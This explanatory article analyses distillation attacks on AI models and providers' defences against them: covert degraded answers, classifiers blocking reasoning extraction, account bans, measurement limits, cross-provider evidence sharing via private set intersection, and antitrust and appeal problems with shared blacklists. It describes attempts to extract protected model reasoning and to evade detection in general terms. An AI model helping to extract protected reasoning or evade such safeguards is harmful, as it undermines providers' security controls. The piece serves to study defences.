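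A provider could also give suspected distillers less useful answers without telling them. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend targeted changes to responses when a provider suspects malicious distillation, according to eSecurity Planet.

In June 2026 Anthropic announced hidden safeguards of this type in its Fable 5 model, aimed at people who use the model to develop competing ones. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the announcement and believes it was the company's first of this kind. The safeguards alter the user's prompt or the model's internal workings to make its help less effective. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Its safeguards against distillation, by contrast, are visible to the user.

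Hidden responses, such as giving a suspected account worse answers, make it harder for an operator to find out which accounts or prompts the provider noticed. But an honest customer who is wrongly suspected may not know to appeal, as they would if they lost their account, and may blame their own prompt or build a product on bad code. The response may not stay hidden either, since a distiller who tests the answers before training on them could notice the drop in quality.

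### Anthropic's defences of October 2026

Anthropic has focused on making its models' output less useful for distillation, mainly by protecting Claude's reasoning. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) describes an Anthropic test in which a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%.

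The new measures restrict how customers can move protected reasoning between models, conversations and accounts. API accounts created after 31 August 2026 also can't edit certain earlier parts of a conversation. A two-stage classifier looks for attempts to extract the reasoning and blocks them. These measures can work even when Anthropic has not linked an operator's accounts.

Anthropic also lowers usage limits for accounts that keep trying, and it has banned tens of thousands of accounts connected with distillation, some within two hours of the start of an attack. At the peak rate of Alibaba's accounts, an account would get about 70 answers in two hours. If replacing it cost 26 cents, the average price of a US phone verification, each answer would cost less than half a cent more. Bans this fast would therefore discourage a well-funded company only if accounts were expensive or the answers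 were less valuable.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that distillers now harvest around 90 to 99% less data. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), this figure counts only the reasoning tokens that distillers extract, which have fallen by a factor of 10 to 100. The safeguards would therefore count as completely successful against a distiller who stopped collecting reasoning but collected as many final answers as before.

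Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that the figure comes from Anthropic's own estimates of extraction on its platform. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not yet faced a highly sophisticated, persistent attempt to get round all the new protections at once, and that it doesn't know how long the improvement will last.

The classifier's stated false positive rate is below 0.1%. If that is a share of requests, a service with 10 million innocent requests a day would wrongly block up to 10,000 of them. Most of the blocked requests would probably come from developers whose software handles the model's reasoning for ordinary purposes, so a few customers may be blocked often while most are never blocked.

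Some developers also had to update their software to work with the new restrictions. Since 24 September, Anthropic has again charged for certain blocked requests, in categories where it says the false positive rate is below 0.1%. This adds at most about 0.1% to the average honest customer's bill, while the operators of a campaign pay for every failed attempt. But a developer whose product keeps triggering the classifier can pay more than that average for requests that get no answer.

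The defences also cost Anthropic money. According to 许, the company turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic and called the lost revenue meaningful. Distillers pay for access, so a provider that doesn't block them earns more in the short term.

### How much of the fall is real?

Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. If the share it recognises has changed, the real amount left is

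real remainder = measured remainder × (share recognised before / share recognised now)

Suppose Anthropic recognised 80% of extraction before the new defences, and the amount it measured then fell by 90%. If it still recognises 80%, actual extraction also fell by 90%. If distillers have become better at hiding and it now recognises only 20%, actual extraction is at 40% of its earlier level, a fall of 60%. If actual extraction did not fall at all, the share Anthropic recognises must have dropped tenfold, from 80% to 8%. If the measured fall were 99%, that share would have to have dropped a hundredfold.

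The fall is therefore probably real, but it may be considerably smaller than measured. It could also be larger, if the new classifiers recognise attempts that the old methods missed.

Distillers may also have switched to material that Anthropic doesn't count. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, by Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), argues that most tests of defences against distillation stop too early. They measure the copied model immediately after distillation, but a real company would then train it with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for success. After that training, data that anyone can easily get from current services improved the copied model's reasoning as much as the full hidden reasoning did.

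OpenAI's results point in the other direction. It trained copies of one model on either exact reasoning or summaries, using coding and defensive security tasks. The copies trained on exact reasoning did better even after some reinforcement learning, as O’Shei reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026). OpenAI describes the reinforcement learning as light, so more of it might have closed the gap. The subject may matter too, because Javaheri and colleagues studied reasoning ability and OpenAI studied cybersecurity. If Javaheri and colleagues' result holds more widely, protecting the reasoning will delay a determined company and raise its costs, but won't stop it from copying the ability.

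A controlled test avoids the problem of unseen extraction because the testers know about every attempt. In OpenAI's internal test, attacks on protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. At those rates, a campaign of a million attempts would yield 540,000 pieces of reasoning from the older model and 2,000 from the newer one. But the test covers only the methods that OpenAI's attackers tried, and a real operator may find another.

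Hiding the reasoning harms honest users in a way that a false positive rate doesn't measure. O’Shei argues that people who run agents need to see the reasoning because it is often the first sign that an agent has gone wrong, and without it a faulty process may run longer before anyone notices.

### What one provider can see of a campaign

Distillers can also move to another company's model. Anthropic warns of this and urges other developers to build similar defences. Distillation could therefore fall at one provider while the total barely changes, and that provider could not tell from its own records whether distillers had stopped or moved.

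Even a campaign that never moves between providers may use models from several of them from the start. Suppose an operator divides its requests equally among three providers, and the requests each provider receives add 4 to the log odds that they belong to a campaign. If the prior odds are 1 to 10,000, a log odds of −9.2, each provider's evidence raises the log odds to −5.2, or about 1 to 180. If the three sets of evidence are independent, combining them raises the log odds to 2.8, or about 16 to 1. A provider with only its own evidence would not have much reason to investigate, but all three would if they could combine their evidence.

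A task split across providers is even harder to detect. If each company receives one harmless part, its own logs may contain nothing suspicious. To detect the task, the companies would have to compare requests as well as lists of suspicious accounts, which would mean showing competitors what innocent customers asked.

Cloud companies that sell access to Claude hold another part of the evidence. They collect their customers' payment and registration details, so Anthropic may see the requests without the details that would link the requests to other accounts.

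### What the companies exchange

Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI labs, cloud providers and authorities. An indicator is a detail, such as a network address, that may reveal the same operator elsewhere, but Anthropic does not list the ones it shares. Other companies also confirmed some of Anthropic's attributions in the February cases.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exchange information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Claw Times, summarising a Bloomberg report from April 2026, says that OpenAI confirmed taking part, while Anthropic, Google and the Forum declined to comment. The Forum has also published an issue brief on methods distillers use to extract reasoning. The brief warns that every method it describes also has innocent uses, which makes detection difficult.

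Companies can share information about weaknesses in their models as well as indicators. After its July case, OpenAI fixed a fault that had let users recover protected reasoning. Johnson reports that OpenAI believes other companies' models have the same weakness and has passed information about the incident to groups including the Forum. This kind of sharing is the easiest to defend, because a company that learns of a fault can fix it for everyone without naming a customer or deciding who is guilty.

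Governments receive information from companies and also publish it. OpenAI gave the US House committee on China an account of how DeepSeek employees obtained access to US models, which Just Security says fits the pattern Anthropic described. In an April 2026 White House memo, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused China of campaigns that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, according to ASIS International. In September, the security agencies' advisory recommended that providers share intelligence with each other.

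Agencies may know things that companies can't, such as who owns a foreign server. But they have interests of their own, and a customer has less protection when a provider hands over records voluntarily than when a court orders it to.

### Finding matches without showing the lists

Sharing a list of suspicious cards and internet addresses reveals who a company's customers are. Companies could replace each entry with a hash, a fixed-length code that a public formula calculates from the text, but this offers little protection. The older type of internet address, IPv4, has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so the recipient can hash them all and find which address matches each code.

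Private set intersection lets two companies find the entries their lists have in common while revealing almost nothing about the rest. In one version, the companies agree on a large prime number, p, and on a public rule that turns each entry into a number. The first company chooses a secret exponent, a, and the second chooses its own, b.

1. The first company raises each of its numbers to the power a and sends the remainders after division by p.
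2. The second company raises these to the power b and returns the new remainders in the same order.
3. The second company raises its own numbers to the power b and sends those remainders too.
4. The first company raises them to the power a and looks for values that appear in both results.

An entry on both lists produces the same value, because (xᵃ)ᵇ = (xᵇ)ᵃ. For example, let p be 23, a be 3 and b be 7, and suppose both companies have a card that becomes the number 5. The first company sends 10, the remainder when 5³ is divided by 23, and the second turns it into 14. The second company sends 17, the remainder when 5⁷ is divided by 23, and the first also turns it into 14. A card that becomes 6 and is only on the first company's list ends up as 4, which matches nothing. With a prime hundreds of digits long, neither company can practically work backwards from the other's values.

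The method finds only exact matches. It can match a card that an operator used at both companies, but it can't link two cards from one supplier, requests with similar timing, or the same question in different words. When an operator buys separate resources for each provider, these inexact similarities are often the evidence that remains.

A company can also cheat by adding guesses to its list. If it entered every possible phone number in a country, the matches would reveal all the numbers from that country on the other company's list. Capping the length of the lists makes this harder. So does requiring each company to prove that its own customers used the numbers it enters, but this makes the system more complex and requires someone who can vouch for the numbers to cooperate.

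Even an honest match proves little. Two companies may both have flagged a university's network because a few students misused their models, and the match then implicates everyone who studies there. To find out more, the companies have to exchange account details, and the privacy of the matching step no longer protects the people those details describe.

### When competitors share a blacklist

Competition law in the US and the EU restricts agreements between rivals to shut out another company. The US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information should not raise competition concerns. Distillation raises more concern, because the suspected attacker often competes with every provider that receives the shared information. If the three largest US providers agreed to refuse to serve a small AI company, they could damage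 it whether or not the accusation was true.

Providers reduce the legal risk if they exchange technical facts but not prices or sales figures, and decide separately what to do about each account. Separate decisions also protect customers. Suppose each of three providers wrongly bans 1 in 1,000 honest customers, and the errors are independent. An honest customer who uses all three has a 1 in a billion chance of losing every account. If each provider copies the others' bans, the chance rises to about 1 in 330.

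A ban that one company copies from another can also be mistaken for independent confirmation. Suppose one company reports an account holder, and a second bans the same person because of the report. If the first company then treats that ban as new evidence, it counts its original alarm twice, which would turn a likelihood ratio of 20 into 400. The same can happen with government warnings, since the September advisory repeats some of what the companies had disclosed. Reports therefore need to identify the source of their evidence, so that recipients can tell a second observation from a repeat of the first.

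Indicators also go out of date. Phone companies reassign old numbers and internet providers reassign IP addresses, so an indicator that was correct in March may point to an unrelated person in September.

Appeals are already hard at a single provider, and a shared list can make them harder. A company that closes an account because of the list may not have the evidence, and the company that does may never have had the person as a customer, so each can send the person to the other. Providers could avoid this by treating a shared indicator as a reason to check their own records, and banning only if those records support it. The company that acted could then explain its decision and hear the appeal. If it found a mistake, every company that had received the indicator would need the correction too.
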